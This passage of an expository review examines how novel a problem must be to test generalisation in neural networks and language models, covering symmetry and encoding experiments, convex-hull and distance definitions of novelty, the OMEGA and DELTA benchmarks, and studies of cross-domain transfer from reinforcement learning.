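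The symmetry makes the convolutional network less flexible. A fully connected network can compute every function that the convolutional one can, and others too, including "copy the first four digits and always end with 0". The convolutional network generalises correctly because it cannot treat the last position differently. People seem to rely on a similar assumption. Mitchell and Bowers expect that people would also struggle to extend a pattern to a new symbol if it used arbitrary symbols in a scrambled order, such as the input !h*7@ with the output 8j?:y.

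Copying is not quite the strictest test, because most odd numbers also contain 1s in positions where some even number had them. Mitchell and Bowers's second experiment met the strictest standard. The network had to classify sentences as ABA or ABB. The sentences used the syllables from the infant study, eight for training and four others for testing. Each syllable had its own input unit at each of the three positions in a sentence, so the test sentences shared no active input units with the training sentences.

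This time the network was convolutional, with weights shared across syllables. For each syllable, the filters receive three numbers that indicate whether it occurs first, second and third. In "wo fe wo", the numbers for "wo" are 1, 0, 1 and those for "fe" are 0, 1, 0. One filter learns to respond most strongly to 1, 0, 1, which occurs only in ABA sentences, and another to 0, 1, 1, which occurs only in ABB sentences. The network then keeps each filter's strongest response and discards which syllable produced it, so replacing one syllable with another leaves the answer unchanged. The network got 100 percent on the new syllables, while a version without shared weights got 45 percent, about chance. The test had only four sentences, but the scores are averages over 100 random starts.

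The paper's title is true of the input units but less clearly true of the whole network. "Ga ti ga" and "wo fe wo" share no active input units, yet both strongly activate the same filter. McClelland and Plaut had this kind of overlap in mind, and it would also count as an identical element in Thorndike's sense.

### Changing the code

Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, kept ordinary connections and compared ways of coding the input objects as numbers. They used entirely separate vocabularies for training and testing, so that memorising facts about particular objects could not help.

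In a one-hot code, each object has its own unit, which is 1 for that object and 0 for all others. A new object activates a unit whose weights training never changed, as in the copying task. Another code has a unit for each property, such as red, blue, square or circle. After training on a red square and a blue circle, a network can handle a red circle, because the red and circle units were both active during training. If training included no circles, the circle unit is untrained and its effect is unpredictable.

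The code that worked was a random vector, or list of numbers, for each object. No single unit stands for an object or a property. Every unit is active for every object, so training adjusts all the weights, and a new object uses those same weights with different values. Geiger and colleagues also tried vectors they had pretrained on tasks such as telling whether an object was blue.

A plain network learned to judge whether two objects were the same, with each object represented by ten numbers. On new objects, it did better than chance almost immediately but needed more than 1,000 examples to become nearly perfect. Pretrained vectors sped up learning but were not necessary.

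Geiger and colleagues wrote out one set of weights that would solve the task. For each position in the vectors a and b, one hidden unit computes a − b and another computes b − a, and each replaces a negative result with zero. These units are all zero if the objects are identical, and at least one is positive otherwise, so an output unit only has to add them up. The method doesn't depend on which objects are compared, though the trained network may have found a different one.

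Geiger and colleagues also had a recurrent network complete ABA sequences. A standard language model chooses each next word from a fixed list, and training never rewards it for choosing a word that does not occur in the training data, which is the problem of output independence again. They had their network predict a vector instead and took the word with the nearest vector as its output. They trained it on 380 ABA sequences from a vocabulary of 20 items, with no examples of wrong patterns. The network learned to continue a new item x with some other item and then x again, but only after tens of thousands of presentations.

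In a harder task, the network was given two pairs of objects and had to determine whether both pairs had the same relation, either "same" or "different". A network trained from scratch needed more than 20,000 examples. When the researchers reused the network that could already compare two objects, it scored above chance with no further training and was nearly perfect within 2,000 examples. This is positive transfer from a simple relation to a more complex one, although the researchers fitted the pieces together by hand.

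Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, tested how many symbols a plain network needs to learn "same" and "different" for new symbols. They were responding to a proof by Boix-Adsera and colleagues that such a network can never learn this if it receives one-hot codes directly. The proof considers two symbols, A and B, that are absent from training. Their input units are never active, so swapping them would not change what the network learns. Each place in a pair has its own units, so one can swap A and B in the second place only, which turns AA into AB. Averaged over random starting weights, the network must therefore give AA and AB the same answer, even though only AA is "same".

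An embedding layer, which most language models have, removes the problem. It is a table that gives each symbol a vector. Both positions in the pair use the same table, so a swap of A and B must apply to both. The swap turns AA into BB, which is still a "same" pair. The table is another case of weight sharing, here between the two positions.

Tong and Pehlevan trained networks of this kind on half of a set of symbols and tested them on the other half. The networks scored well above chance on the new symbols when the full set had more than about 512, and nearly perfectly when it had more than about 4,096.

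Coverage may explain much of this success. Tong and Pehlevan prove that a network will generalise if its answers and the correct ones both change smoothly with the input, if it fits the training examples closely, and if every new input lies near enough to a training input. Adding symbols to the training set makes it likelier that a new symbol's vector lies near one seen in training. They present these conditions as a rough upper limit on how much variety the network needs, and a network might succeed with less by learning a real comparison. But a test symbol's vector may lie close to a training vector even if the symbol itself never occurred in training.

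### New shapes in images

A drawing can be new to a neural network even if all of its input units are familiar. Other drawings in training will have activated the same pixels as a new black-and-white drawing, yet networks do very poorly at telling whether two new shapes are the same.

Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, trained networks on images that each contained two objects. The four sets of objects were random squiggles, handwritten characters, coloured and textured shapes, and photographs of real things. Each set had 1,200 objects for training and 100 others for the final test. Networks that started from random weights and were trained on squiggles did no better than chance on new squiggles.

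Pretraining changed the result, and the best models were pretrained with CLIP, a method that teaches a model to match images with captions. After further training on any one of the four sets, they scored close to 100 percent on new objects of the same type. Without that further training, a simple classifier that used their encoding still scored between 80 and 100 percent, so pretraining had already produced much of what the task needs.

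Transfer to other types of object depended on what the further training contained. The table gives the accuracy of one CLIP vision transformer for each combination, where chance is 50 percent.

| Further training on | Squiggles | Characters | Coloured shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 |
| Characters | 55.3 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 91.2 |
| Coloured shapes | 50.0 | 55.4 | 100 | 100 |
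| Photographs | 50.0 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 100 |

The model trained on squiggles averaged 97.8 percent on the other three types. The model trained on coloured shapes was perfect on photographs but at chance on squiggles. Pairs of coloured objects can be told apart by colour or texture, and Tartaglini and colleagues found that models tend to use these where they can. Squiggles have neither, so a model has to compare outlines, which also works on the other types. The figures are medians of five runs, and in one run the squiggle-trained model transferred much less well.

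### The same test can be new for one system and familiar to another

Together, these experiments show that whether a feature is novel depends on both the test items and how the learner encodes the input. Here is how networks of different designs handle the syllable "wo", which was absent from training.

| Design of the network | What "wo" activates | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| One unit per syllable, separate weights | A unit with untrained weights | Guessing, as in the 45 percent that Mitchell and Bowers found |
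| One unit per syllable, weights shared across syllables | A new unit with weights that other syllables have trained | Success, if the shared weights suit the task |
| One unit per speech sound | The units for w and o | Success only if training covered these sounds and their order |
| A random vector for each syllable | The same units as every other syllable, at new values | Success after enough varied examples, as in the work of Geiger and colleagues |

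To design a strictly new test, a researcher therefore has to know both what was in the system's training data and how the system encodes its inputs. Language models usually break an invented word such as "blicket" into familiar pieces of text, so novelty for them is mostly a matter of degree.

Encoding also affects how to interpret a failure. The fully connected network in the copying task failed because one of its input units was untrained, and it would have failed in the same way on any other rule involving that digit. The failure is evidence about the network's design, but it is little evidence about how well the network would reason with features it could use.

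### Does success require built-in symbols?

These results refute the simplest version of the 1998 claim, that a network must contain explicit variables from the start to extend a rule to new items. The network that Mitchell and Bowers used had no explicit variables, began with random weights and learned by backpropagation. The plain network that Geiger and colleagues trained to compare objects did not even have shared weights.

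Marcus can answer that the convolutional network is really a symbolic system. In 1998 he considered a proposed model that moves a window along the string and passes one digit at a time through a single connection. He agreed that it would copy any number, but only because it follows a plainly symbolic procedure, "for each digit, copy it". A convolutional layer does almost the same thing at all positions at once. Mitchell and Bowers partly accept the comparison. They describe variables and shared weights as two ways of implementing the same symmetry. But a rule with a variable covers every value in one statement, whereas the network holds a copy of the rule for every word.

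If someone adds a thirteenth word, the network needs new units with copied weights, while a rule with a variable needs no change. But Marcus concedes that every finite machine, including a brain, has some limit on the items it can handle, so the rule is just more efficient.

The convolutional network's designers built in only the assumption that all positions work alike. The network learned from the examples to copy, and the same design could have learned to turn every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0. In Chollet's terms, its prior knowledge covered part of the solution and training supplied the rest.

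The better argument for Marcus's side is that Mitchell and Bowers chose the symmetry for each network. They worked out which changes should not matter in each task and designed a network to suit. The network for digits shares weights across positions, and the network for syllables shares them across words. A person can do both tasks without anyone redesigning their brain, so a theory of general ability has to explain how a learner finds the right symmetry for itself.

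In *A Relational Inductive Bias for Dimensional Abstraction in Neural Networks*, Campbell and Cohen (2024) take a middle position, building in a step that measures the distance between the network's encodings of two images, but no symbols. Their network learned to judge the similarity of shapes faster than a standard one and was quicker to extend this to sizes and brightnesses outside the training range. Built-in comparisons can also be a handicap. Tong and Pehlevan found that a network with hand-picked comparisons was the most efficient when these fitted the task, but its simplest version failed to learn to pick out the one point that lay off a line, which a plain network did learn.

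Marcus has a different answer to the random vectors. He never denied that networks can generalise to new combinations of familiar features, and a new vector of familiar units is arguably such a combination. But this answer weakens his evidence from people. If infants encode every syllable with units that earlier sounds have already trained, "wo" is not strictly new to them either, and their success no longer shows that they can do something networks cannot.

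Geiger and colleagues think that whether a successful network contains symbols is increasingly a question of terminology, since trained networks can develop internal parts that function as variables. The question does become pointless if every success counts as proof of hidden symbols. Under Marcus's stricter condition, a network implements a symbolic procedure only if both its predictions and its intermediate states match those of the procedure. Researchers can check this by examining the network, but a match would not show that the symbols were there before learning began.

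The difference in the amount of practice is easier to measure. The infants heard 48 sentences, all of one pattern. The convolutional network learned from 32 labelled sentences of both patterns, but it went through them 1,000 times and had a symmetry its designers had chosen for the task. The recurrent network had no such symmetry and needed tens of thousands of presentations. The infants had already been listening to speech for seven months, and nobody has measured how much that experience contributed.

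## How different from its training must a problem be to count as new?

A digit is clearly new if it appears in a test but not in the training data. Language models rarely face such clear cases, so researchers who test them ask whether a whole problem is new, and the answer depends on which of several definitions they use.

A problem can be new in its subject or in the reasoning it requires. Suppose a model has trained on ordinary mathematics exercises. If it is asked how many milligrams of a drug a 70-kilogram patient needs at 2 milligrams per kilogram, the subject is new, but the reasoning is a simple multiplication. Counting the routes across a grid cut in two by a wall with a single gap is still mathematics, but it may need an approach that none of the exercises taught.

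### The name of the domain

The simplest definition is that a problem is new if it comes from a different domain than the training problems. Hu and colleagues used this definition when they trained on mathematics and tested on law. In image research, a domain's name is often just the name of a dataset. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) defines a domain label as a marker of each example's source, such as its dataset or a style like "cartoon" or "sketch".

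Anyone can apply this definition without looking at the problems, but two domains with different names may share reasoning steps. For example, if a model's medical score rises after mathematics training, the gain may come entirely from dosage questions, which require arithmetic.

A related definition uses statistics instead of names and counts a problem as new if it is out-of-distribution. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) includes any statistical difference from the training data, even in word frequency or sentence length. By this standard almost any two collections of text differ, so a test can be out-of-distribution and still be very easy.

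### Position relative to the training data

A geometric definition avoids names altogether. A computer stores each input as a list of numbers, so one can treat it as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. A small picture of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in 784 dimensions. The convex hull of the training data is the region the training points enclose. In two dimensions it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A point x lies in the hull of the training points x₁ to x_N if it is a weighted average of them:

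x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1

Predicting inside the hull is called interpolation, and predicting outside it is called extrapolation. Many researchers assumed that neural networks interpolate well and extrapolate badly, which would make the edge of the hull a natural boundary between familiar and new problems.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that this boundary is useless for most data. A point is outside the hull if there is even one direction in which it lies beyond every training point. The more dimensions a space has, the more directions there are, and the likelier it becomes that at least one of them puts the point outside. They cite a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point is almost certain to lie outside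 the hull if the number of training points is below

N = 2^(d/2) / d

and almost certain to lie inside if it is above. The theorem is exact only in the limit, but it gives an idea of the scale. In 20 dimensions the formula gives about 51 points, and in 100 dimensions about 11 trillion. For the 784 dimensions of a small picture it gives roughly 10^115, far more than anyone could collect.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already made a similar point. Most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape is close to its surface. In a 100-dimensional ball, the outermost 5 percent of the radius holds 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4 percent, of the volume. Even test points from the same source as the training data therefore tend to fall outside the training data's convex hull.

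Real images don't fill a ball evenly, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested three standard image collections. In one test, they replaced the raw pixels with a network's encoding of each image as 512 numbers and kept a random selection of those numbers. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, 90 percent of test images lay inside the hull when they kept 10 numbers, 26 percent with 20, and 1 percent with 30. Networks of this kind classify such images well, so a definition that counts nearly all of them as new cannot tell a hard test from an easy one.

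Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepted the facts about high dimensions but objected to the choice of space. A town can lie between two others along a winding road without being on the straight line that joins them on a map. Similarly, a network's encoding may use many numbers to describe a position that depends on only a few.

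To find those few, he trained a second network to compress the 128 numbers in the last hidden layer of an image classifier into a much shorter list and then restore them. Four or eight numbers were enough to keep the classifier's accuracy, and better classifiers needed fewer. In this smaller space almost all the test images lay inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues had shown, using the corners of a high-dimensional cube, that compressing data can make points outside the hull appear to lie inside it. Both results are correct, because whether a point lies inside the hull depends on the space in which one measures.

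Bonnasse-Gahot then found that the hull mattered little even in the smaller space. When he used 16 numbers, about half the test images lay inside the hull and half outside. Distance to the nearest training example was a much more reliable predictor of whether the classifier would be right than whether the image was inside the hull. The classifier usually labeled images outside the hull correctly if they were near a training example, and it was more likely to mislabel images inside the hull that were far from any training example. This fits the idea of coverage, since distances are short where training examples are dense.

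Distance is a better definition of novelty than the hull, and it makes novelty a matter of degree. But the experiments used only small classifiers on handwritten digits and ten kinds of object. Distance also works less well for reasoning problems. For example, a text list of scattered blocked squares on a grid looks much like a list of blocked squares that form a wall, but the wall may require a different approach.

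### Why a guarantee needs an assumption

None of these definitions explains when success on the training data should carry over to a new problem. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, proposed an answer for classification, where the system sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories. In their paper, a domain is a source of data, such as photographs or sketches. E_seen is the set of domains available in training, and E_all is the set of all domains the system should handle, including those in E_seen.

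A feature φ turns each input into one number, such as how red an image is. Write P(φ | y, e) for the spread of its values among inputs in domain e whose correct answer is y. Let ρ be a distance between two such spreads. One common choice, total variation, is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The variation of a feature measures how much it changes from one domain to another when the answer stays the same:

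V(φ, E) = the largest ρ( P(φ | y, e), P(φ | y, e′) ) over all answers y and all pairs of domains e, e′ in E

Informativeness measures how well the feature separates one answer from another, using the domain where it does so worst:

I(φ, E) = the average, over pairs of different answers y and y′, of the smallest ρ( P(φ | y, e), P(φ | y′, e) ) over domains e in E

A good feature has low variation and high informativeness. In training, though, one can measure its variation only across E_seen, and what matters is its variation across E_all. Ye and colleagues link the two with an expansion function s. This function never decreases, s(x) is never smaller than x, and s(x) shrinks to 0 as x does. They call a problem learnable if some such function and some threshold δ exist for which

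V(φ, E_all) ≤ s( V(φ, E_seen) ) for every feature with I(φ, E_seen) ≥ δ

The function s(x) limits how much an informative feature can vary across all domains, given its variation x across the training domains. If s(x) = 3x, a feature that varies by 0.1 across the training domains can vary by at most 0.3 across all domains. If all the domains are alike, s(x) = x is enough, and the new domains add no difficulty. A steeper function allows features to change more outside the training domains, so s also measures how new the unseen domains are.

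They give an example in which the condition fails. In every training domain, pictures of the digit 0 have a red background and pictures of the digit 1 have a blue one. In the other domains the colours are swapped. Within the training domains, colour is perfectly informative and each digit's colour never varies, so I = 1 and V(φ, E_seen) = 0. Across all domains, zeros can be red or blue, so V(φ, E_all) = 1. The condition would require 1 ≤ s(0), but s(0) is 0, so no expansion function works. The training data fit recognising digits and recognising colours equally well, just as the even numbers in Marcus's copying task fitted two rules.

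When the problem is learnable, Ye and colleagues can limit the damage. They define the error as the loss in the worst of all domains minus the loss in the worst training domain. For a classifier whose last step is a weighted sum of its features, they prove that

error ≤ constant × s( variation of the classifier's features across E_seen )

Variation here means the largest variation in any weighted combination of the features. They also prove that for some problems the error is at least a constant times the same quantity, so this limit cannot be improved much.

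The guarantee holds only if s exists, which can never be confirmed from the training domains alone. Ye and colleagues found such functions for Office-Home, a collection of images of everyday objects in four styles, by plotting about two million features from thousands of trained networks. No function fitted when they included uninformative features, but one did once δ reached 0.15. They could draw the plot only because they also had the images from the "unseen" domains. When they applied the theory by choosing between trained networks for low variation as well as accuracy, average accuracy on unseen domains rose by a modest 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points across three collections.

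Arjovsky says that generalizing to data unlike the training data is, in general, impossible without assumptions about the task. These assumptions must be weak enough to be true in practice but strong enough to improve the predictions. Expecting a model to do well on a new problem therefore means assuming that something it learned still holds there, and definitions of novelty differ mainly in what still holds.

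### New combinations and new methods

One can define a reasoning problem's novelty by what the solver has to do. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, June 2025) applies this idea to a set of mathematics problems built from 40 templates in six areas: arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics (the mathematics of counting), number theory, geometry, and logic and puzzles. A program fills in each template with numbers or shapes and works out the answer, so the researchers can produce any number of problems at a chosen level of complexity. Many of the problems resemble steps in questions from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard contest for school students.

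They borrowed three kinds of novelty from the philosopher Margaret Boden's work on creativity.

- **Exploratory** problems need a known method on a more complex case. One template produces logic puzzles in which clues determine who lives in which house. The training puzzles have sizes 2 and 3, counting the people or their attributes, whichever is more numerous, and the test puzzles have size 4.
- **Compositional** problems need two known skills together. In training, the model finds the highest common factor of two whole numbers, such as 21385 and 2961, and separately finds the roots of polynomials. The test asks for the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. They factorise into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1.
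- **Transformative** problems look like the training problems but call for a different approach. In training, the model counts the routes across a grid with scattered blocked squares, moving only right or up. In the test, a wall blocks nine of the ten squares in one column of a 10 by 10 grid. Every route has to pass through the gap at the top, and the only choice left is the height at which to make the first move to the right, so there are ten routes.

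Each test has a matching training set, which rules out some other explanations of failure. For exploratory tests, the two sets differ only in complexity. For compositional tests, the training set includes both skills but no problem that combines them. For transformative tests, both sets come from the same family of problems. The researchers also chose training problems that were hard for the model at first, so that it had something to learn.

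Reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems for each setting gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, large but uneven exploratory gains. On the logic puzzles, where the model started at 30 percent, accuracy rose by 61 percentage points at the trained sizes and 53 at the larger size. On geometry, it rose by 31 points at the trained levels but only 8 at the harder one. Training on harder problems did not always help with still harder ones. For highest common factors, accuracy at the fifth level stayed at 3 percent even after training on the four levels below it.

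The model learned separate skills well but seldom combined them. In one setting, its accuracy on a task about rotating polygons rose by almost 70 points from 13 percent. On problems that needed both skills, it improved little or not at all in most settings, and not at all in the example with polynomials. Its gains in the two best settings were 7.5 and 15 points. When the researchers replaced one of the two skills in these settings with a neighbouring one, the gain shrank, and when they replaced both, it often vanished or turned into a loss. This suggests that the training skills contributed to the gains.

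Training made the model much better at the familiar problems but hardly improved its scores on the transformative ones, which were often 0 percent even after training. In the setting on matrix rank (the number of independent rows in a table of numbers), accuracy rose by 56 points on the familiar version but fell from 70 to 40 percent on the transformative version. Luchins and Luchins found the same kind of negative transfer with water jars. In a geometry setting, the transformative score rose by 10 points, but the researchers read the solutions and found that the model was still using its old method, which happened to work on the simpler transformative problems.

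The compositional and transformative tests had only 20 to 50 problems per setting, so a gain of 10 points means solving two to five more problems. The near-zero scores recur across settings, which makes them more convincing than the small gains.

OMEGA also shows why these definitions are hard to apply. Whether a problem requires a new method depends on which methods the solver already has. The matrix problems were supposed to require a new insight, but the model solved 70 percent of them before the experiment began. The wall on the grid does not require a new method either, since a solver can still reach ten by adding up the number of routes to each square in turn. Whether a combination is new similarly depends on what counts as a part, and the same difficulty arose with Thorndike's elements. It also depends on whether the combination occurred in training, which is hard to check because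 40 templates already give 780 possible pairs, and pretraining data contain far more skills.

Sun, Cao and colleagues, some of whom had worked on OMEGA, pointed out in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) that OMEGA's topics could well appear in pretraining data. For their own set of programming problems, DELTA, they devised puzzles meant to be entirely new. They based these on Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which players build machines that sort robots by coloured tapes, and invented a programming language for it. They argued that no model could have learned from the old solutions, which survived only as images, and that the puzzles need a different kind of thinking from ordinary programming. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, solved none of the puzzles in one family in 128 attempts at each. The team then trained it, first rewarding it for the share of checks its programs passed and later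 only for complete solutions. It still almost always failed for about 450 training steps, after which its success rate rose sharply to nearly 100 percent on test puzzles from the same family.

This shows that training can teach a model to solve a kind of problem it could not solve at all before, although the test puzzles were new only in their details. The puzzles may also be less novel than the language. The team notes that the puzzles' logic resembles that of finite-state automata, simple abstract machines described in computer science textbooks.

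DELTA also tests models on OMEGA's three axes, using programs that simulate bouncing balls. A model might train on rotating containers and on rotating objects, then get a problem in which both rotate. The trained model combined skills well, unlike in OMEGA, but still did badly on transformative problems. The two studies differ in model, subject and rewards, so it isn't clear which difference made combining skills easier.

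OMEGA tested DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini, all released between January and April 2025. They scored near the maximum on the simplest problems, but their scores fell towards zero as complexity rose. Even GPT-5 failed on DELTA's hardest Manufactoria puzzles. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the results are out of date. The training experiments have dated less because they compare a model with itself, though larger models with more varied training may well combine skills better than the 7-billion-parameter model did.

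### New to the developers

Chollet calls a problem new in the system-centric sense if the system has not encountered it before, and new in the developer-aware sense only if the system's developers haven't encountered it either. The second sense in effect treats the developers as part of the system.

Chollet uses the history of intelligence tests for machines to explain why a problem should be new to a system's developers as well as to the system. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Thomas Evans wrote a program called ANALOGY that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Evans knew what the puzzles were like and built a way of solving them into the program, so it could solve puzzles it had never encountered without having to work out a method. Chollet makes the same objection to testing a system on many tasks at once, because developers who know the list can prepare for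 every task on it.

He then distinguishes degrees of generalisation:

- **None.** The system faces no uncertainty. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game doesn't generalise to positions it has never played.
- **Local.** The system handles new examples of a known task after training on many similar ones, such as telling cats from dogs in new photographs.
- **Broad.** The system handles a wide category of related tasks, including situations its makers could not foresee. His example is a robot that can walk into any kitchen and make coffee.
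- **Extreme.** The system handles entirely new tasks that share only abstract similarities with anything before. In 2019 Chollet thought that only people, and possibly some animals, could do this.

For people, evolution is the counterpart of the developer, and people today handle many situations that never arose while the human mind was evolving.

These levels describe how general a system is, but they have no measurable boundaries, and two researchers could disagree about whether a set of tasks is one broad category or several. OMEGA's exploratory tests, for example, go slightly beyond local generalisation because the harder puzzles lie outside the training range.

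The developer-aware condition is the strictest definition for whole problems. It also best fits the argument that success on new problems shows general ability, because it excludes both practice and built-in solutions. But it is hard to apply to language models. Their developers collect trillions of words that nobody reads in full, so a problem may surprise every developer and still be in the training data. Developers also learn about a test from its results. Mucsányi and colleagues note that researchers who pick the design with the best test score have used information about the test, even if the model never trained on it, so at best they can "spoil the test set less". A problem also stops being new once it is published, so developers can now prepare for DELTA's puzzles, which they could not have done before September 2025.

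Mucsányi and colleagues add that the question may not always matter. If a model's training covered everything its users will ask, it will serve them well whether or not any of their questions are new. But whether the questions are new does matter to a researcher who wants to infer general ability from the model's success.

### What a researcher would have to know

Each definition requires some knowledge of how the model was trained, which outsiders often lack for commercial models.

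| Definition | A problem is new if | What one must know about the training | Can an outsider know this for a commercial model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the domain | it belongs to a domain that the training left out | Which domains it covered | Seldom in detail, but pretraining probably included every common subject |
| Statistics of the source | it comes from a source that differs statistically from the training data | The statistics of the data | No, but almost any test qualifies |
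| Convex hull | it lies outside the region that the training points enclose | Every training input and how the model encodes it | No, but with raw high-dimensional inputs almost every problem qualifies |
| Distance | it lies far from the nearest training example | Every training input and how the model encodes it | No |
| Expansion function | useful features vary much more across all domains than across those in training | How each feature varies in training, plus an assumption about the other domains | No, and even the developers have to make the assumption |
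| Combination | its parts occurred in training, but never together | Every combination that occurred | No |
| Method | no method the model has learned is enough to solve it | Which methods it has learned | Partly, by testing the model on similar problems and reading its solutions |
| Developer-aware | neither the model nor its developers had encountered it | All the training data and everything the developers prepared for | Only roughly, by writing problems after the model is finished and keeping them private |

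## Does training in one domain raise scores in others?

Outsiders cannot list everything a commercial model was trained on, but they can control the further training of a model whose weights have been released. Most experiments on transfer between domains do this. Researchers test a base model on several domains, train it further on problems from one of them, then test it again and measure the change in each score.

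The base model's scores already reflect its earlier training, so this training alone cannot raise them further, though it can make a further rise possible. Overlap between the test questions and the earlier training data can also distort the scores both before and after the new training.

Two studies from 2025 used this design but emphasized different findings. Hu and colleagues stressed that gains from reinforcement learning mostly stay close to the training domain. Huan, Li and colleagues, in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, stressed that gains from training on mathematics spread widely under reinforcement learning, and that supervised fine-tuning often damages other abilities.

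### Eighteen released models

Hu and colleagues began with models other people had trained. In April 2025 they collected 466 candidates from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and narrowed them down to 31 that had definitely gone through reinforcement learning. They kept 12 small ones with published training data and added others, mostly larger versions of the same models, for a total of 18. They tested each model and its base model on the 16 benchmarks.

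On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the domains a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others. Only ten of the 18 models improved in their own training domains, and six improved outside them. The average gain in the training domains comes entirely from two models, which gained 30.1 and 25.0 points. The other 16 averaged changes of −0.2 points there and −3.7 points elsewhere.

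Those two gains are probably weak evidence about reasoning. Both models belong to the Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder family, which trained on programming problems it generated itself. The 7-billion-parameter version started from a base model that scored 0.5 percent on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, while the 3-billion-parameter base model from the same series scored 67.3 percent. The larger model is unlikely to be that much worse at programming. More likely, its answers were in a format the scoring program couldn't use, and training corrected this. Hu and colleagues report that the trained model lost 23.31 points outside programming, but their paper gives this change as −38.80 elsewhere.

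The 18 models also differ in their algorithms, training data and base models, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the training domain. Hu and colleagues ran their own experiment to isolate it.

### One base model, three training domains

The researchers trained three copies of the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with the same settings, one on 40,000 mathematics problems, one on 40,000 programming problems, and one on 40,000 questions from other subjects. To build the third set, they used a language model to filter out questions that were mathematical, involved code, or only required recalling a fact. They also removed training problems that overlapped with the benchmarks.

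To combine several benchmarks into one figure for a domain, they used this formula:

gain = Σ N_t R_t (A_t − B_t) / Σ N_t R_t

The sums run over the benchmarks t in the domain. N_t is the number of questions in a benchmark, R_t is the number of times the researchers ran it, A_t is the trained model's accuracy and B_t is the base model's. For example, training on mathematics raised accuracy from 27.9 to 31.9 percent on AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition paper, which they ran 16 times. On MATH-500, which has 500 problems and which they ran once, accuracy rose from 84.2 to 87.1 percent. The weights are 30 × 16 = 480 and 500 × 1 = 500, so the combined gain on these two benchmarks is (480 × 4.0 + 500 × 2.9) / 980, or about 3.4 points.

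A gain of three points means more when few errors remain to be corrected. Hu and colleagues therefore also report an odds ratio. The odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and the ratio compares the odds after training with the odds before:

odds ratio = Σ N_t R_t A_t (1 − B_t) / Σ N_t R_t B_t (1 − A_t)

An odds ratio of 1 means no change. On MATH-500, the odds rose from 5.33 to 6.75, a ratio of 1.27. On AIME, they rose from 0.39 to 0.47, a ratio of 1.21, although the gain in percentage points was larger than on MATH-500. For the model trained on mathematics, the combined ratio was 1.19 in mathematics and 0.93 outside it. Both differed from 1 by a statistically significant amount.

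The next table shows the average change for each pair of domains, in percentage points. Each benchmark counts equally in these averages of the published scores, so they differ a little from the weighted figures.

| Trained on | Change in mathematics | Change in programming | Change in knowledge-based subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +2.9 | +1.8 | −1.4 |
| Programming | −1.1 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
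| Knowledge-based subjects | +1.7 | −0.8 | −2.8 |

None of the three models made a statistically significant overall gain outside its training domain. Mathematics training did help with programming, but programming training did not help with mathematics. The programming-trained model's average change on programming benchmarks was small, but its score rose from 11.2 to 25.3 percent on BigCodeBench and fell from 65.2 to 53.0 percent on HumanEval.

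The fall in accuracy on knowledge-based subjects after mathematics training came mostly from the finance benchmark, where accuracy dropped from 52.0 to 44.7 percent. Accuracy in law hardly changed (58.6 to 58.5 percent), and on one of the two medical benchmarks it rose by two points.

The bottom right cell of the table, which shows that the model trained on knowledge-based questions got worse at them, matters most for interpreting the rest of that column. The model did learn its training material, since its reward during training rose by 71 percent, but this didn't carry over to the benchmarks. The two released models trained on finance also got worse at finance, by 3.8 and 3.6 points. Mathematics training may have failed to raise the scores in that column because mathematical reasoning doesn't transfer to such subjects. But nothing else Hu and colleagues tried in this experiment raised them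 either, so the benchmarks may be hard to improve by this kind of training.

### What the starting model had already learned

Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics experiment with a different reinforcement learning algorithm and with a different base model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They conclude that transfer stays weak across these variations, because the gap between gains inside and outside mathematics was always about five points. But the size of the gap does not show whether scores outside mathematics rose or fell. The Llama model gained 6.47 points in mathematics and 1.41 points outside it, both statistically significant, whereas the original model lost 1.81 points outside mathematics.

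The choice of starting model probably explains part of this. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had already learned to imitate a larger model's written reasoning, which is why it could solve 84 percent of MATH-500 before the experiment began. If mathematics training helps in other domains mainly by teaching a model to work through problems in steps, this model could already do that, and the subtraction removed the effect. The experiment measures what additional reinforcement learning does to a model that already reasons at length.

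Huan and colleagues started from an earlier point in training, with Qwen3-14B-Base, which had been pretrained but not yet trained to act as an assistant.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Huan and colleagues trained this model on about 47,000 mathematics problems in three ways. The first was reinforcement learning, in which they rewarded correct final answers and gave no example solutions. The other two were supervised fine-tuning, in which they trained the model to reproduce solutions with correct final answers written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. In one version Qwen3-32B reasoned at length before answering, and in the other it answered more directly.

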